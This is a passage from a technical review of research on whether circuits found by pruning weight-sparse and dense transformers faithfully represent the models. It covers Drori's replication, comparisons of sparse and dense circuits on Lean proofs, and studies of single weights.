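The parts of a circuit that remain after pruning may also not do what they did in the full model. Drori's replication used two-layer models trained on two billion tokens of stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense ones, but four further tests showed that these circuits could misrepresent the model.

The first used a nonsense task. The ordinary task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. A circuit of only about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy, although nothing in the training text would have taught the model to give them. The ordinary task took fewer nodes, about 10, but pruning could still produce a behaviour that the model didn't have.

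Deleting nodes can do this by removing one of two effects that cancel out. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 5. Together they have no effect on the score, but deleting only the second creates a strong preference for "when". A search through thousands of nodes can find many such pairs.

The second test compared attention in the full and pruned models. One head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name in the full model, but spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens in the pruned model. This still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The circuit therefore gives the right answer without reproducing how the full model finds the name.

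The third test compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on the pruned model would therefore misdescribe what these nodes do in the full model.

In the fourth test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. Every example that Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer: match the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the second. They differ when both names have the same gender:

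| First name | Second name | Matching the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Leo | Alex (male) | him | her |

The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they matched, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits had kept only the second rule, so they almost always failed when the genders matched.

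Drori also found that pruning can exaggerate the effect of a few nodes. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before its final prediction. Suppose 20 nodes each push the stream slightly towards the right answer and pruning keeps two. Their combined push is a tenth as strong, but if the rest of the stream has also shrunk to a tenth of its size, rescaling restores the push to full strength. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this change alone doesn't solve the problem.

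Drori stresses that these results show a flaw in the pruning method and are only weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. They may also apply less to the original circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori suggests that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

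Gao and colleagues argue that their method of deleting nodes should harm a circuit much more often than it helps. The nonsense task shows the weakness in this argument, since the search looks specifically for deletions that help. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance, but a node could pass this test while doing a different job in the full model than in the circuit. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts, and in early experiments this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. In a comment on Drori's post, another researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the remaining nodes to delete, so that a circuit could not depend on one convenient set of deletions.

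The circuit for nested lists has better support than most circuits because its predictions also held in the full model. The doubts apply mainly to circuits that researchers have only pruned and counted.

### How the choice of method changes a circuit

Even a circuit that preserves a model's behaviour may be one of several. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a language model can have two circuits for the same task that both perform nearly as well as the full model but share few connections. How closely a circuit matches the model can also depend on the search method. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared two methods for finding circuits of the same size on one benchmark task. On new examples, circuits from one method gave the full model's answer 26 per cent of the time on average, while circuits from the other always did.

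Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how much such choices affect comparisons between sparse and dense models. They trained transformers with nearly the same design as those of Gao and colleagues to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The models had 0, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of their weights set to zero. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the dense models got 94 per cent of proofs right, and those with 90 per cent zeros got 98 per cent. Sparsity therefore did not make the models less capable on this narrow task, so differences between the circuits were not due to the sparse models being weaker.

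The researchers grouped the connections in each circuit by layer, by the kinds of component they join and by their role in simple and combined proofs. They then compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each circuit. The overlap is the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share three groups have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18.

| Models compared | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
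|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Dense and 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Two dense, different seeds | 0.363 | – |
| Two 75% sparse, different seeds | 0.549 | – |

At 75 per cent sparsity, the sparse model's circuits overlapped with the dense model's barely more than expected by chance. At the other sparsity levels, the overlap was above chance but still lower than between two dense models. In token losses, however, a sparse model resembled a dense model about as much as another dense model did. Models that behave similarly may therefore use different circuits. But the differences are only suggestive, because each sparse-dense figure in the table comes from a single pair of models, and the table gives no chance level for the comparisons between seeds.

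Sheng and Fu scored each attention head by its number of connections in the circuit and compared the top ten in the dense and 75 per cent sparse models. With ties broken at random, the overlap was 0.028. Their initial figure was much higher, at 0.666, because many heads had equal scores and the program broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered heads, which favoured the same heads in both models.

Another method scored individual weights and found no overlap between the top ten weights of the two models. This is weak evidence that the models work differently, because two models can learn the same computation in different heads and neurons. In one proof that Sheng and Fu traced in detail, the models used different components for the same broad steps. In each model, an attention head selected relevant parts of the text and passed information on, and later MLP layers raised the score for the right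 answer. Many computations would fit that description, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the models work alike.

Whether greater sparsity makes circuits smaller depends on how researchers define a circuit's parts. When Sheng and Fu counted a query and its key as one node in models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, circuits used 18.5 per cent of all nodes in models with 90 per cent zeros and 20.7 per cent in models with 25 per cent zeros. When they counted queries and keys separately, circuits used about 17 per cent of nodes at both levels of sparsity.

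### Explaining single weights

Studying one weight at a time avoids the problems with pruning because the rest of the model stays in place. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for short rules that describe when a weight matters, and found them far more often in sparse models than in dense ones. The gap between them was much larger under strict testing. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights whose rule passed on the text used to write the rule, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

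| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's sparse model does 1.6 times as well as the dense one in the first column and 6.4 times as well in the last. Many rules for dense weights evidently fit the sample of text more than the weight itself. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, figures that match the middle column.

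The rates probably understate how many weights have a simple role, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and so miss weights that depend on meaning or on much earlier text. In the string-closing circuit, one weight makes the model less likely to close a string too early. A rule that could use only the current token scored −0.98 on this weight, far below the pass mark of 0.75, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens passed with a score of 0.83.

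The results show that the weights of sparse models are easier to read, but both kinds of model could still perform the same computation. The rates for dense models could be low because their axes are rotated, which can keep short rules from describing simple connections.

A circuit description that gives each neuron a single label can leave out much of what the neuron computes. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so it could be labelled a detector of speech verbs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied the 20 most influential of its 86 input weights and found that some raise its activity on these verbs, while others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed" or respond to commas and full stops.

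### If small circuits leave out part of the computation

Small circuits also miss part of what dense models do, and that part can be important. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits in GPT-2 Small for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". When the full model was right, the circuits gave the same answer 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of the time.

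This failure is easy to overlook because the model is rarely wrong. One test set had 225 errors in 26,000 examples. A circuit that matched 99 per cent of the right answers and 14 per cent of the errors would still agree with the model 98.3 per cent of the time. Errors are often close calls that a small change can reverse, which could explain some of the gap, but a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared equally close cases. Adding 63 attention heads at particular positions in the sentence raised one circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, with almost no loss on right answers, so the original circuit had left out parts that help determine what the model does.

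The clearest circuit in a weight-sparse model, which closes strings, is slightly incomplete. Gao and colleagues describe its query as a constant. Fixing the query at a constant on general text raises the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing it raises the loss by 0.000147 nats, so the description accounts for about 82 per cent of the query's contribution. The circuit still explains well how the model closes strings, but the query does a little more on other text.

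Such gaps don't affect the evidence that a sparse solution exists. Gao and colleagues measured pretraining loss on whole, unpruned models, so their larger sparse model would match the dense one's loss even if every circuit they found in it were wrong.

The claim that sparse circuits are about 16 times smaller is less secure, because it depends on pruning in both models. If pruning leaves out the same proportion of each circuit, the ratio stays the same. If the complete circuits were three times the size of the pruned ones in the sparse model but only 1.5 times in the dense model, the ratio would fall to eight. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a more faithful method. The results for single weights make it unlikely that the difference in readability would disappear, but they don't show how large it would be.

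A small circuit in a sparse model is not enough to show that a dense model's own method needs few connections. The evidence would be stronger if, on many tasks, the two models made the same unusual errors and edits to one had the same effect when applied to the other. Researchers can also start from the dense model, as Yan and colleagues did when they replaced its matrices with products of sparse ones. This keeps the method closer to the original, though even a good approximation might not reproduce the dense model's rare errors.

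If sparse and dense models reach the same loss by different methods, the match still holds, but it is harder to extend to more capable models. Larger dense models may depend on methods that have no practical sparse counterpart, so the compute needed to match a small dense model would be a poor basis for estimating the compute needed to match a large one. If both kinds of model use the same methods, what works in a small sparse model may also work in a larger one.
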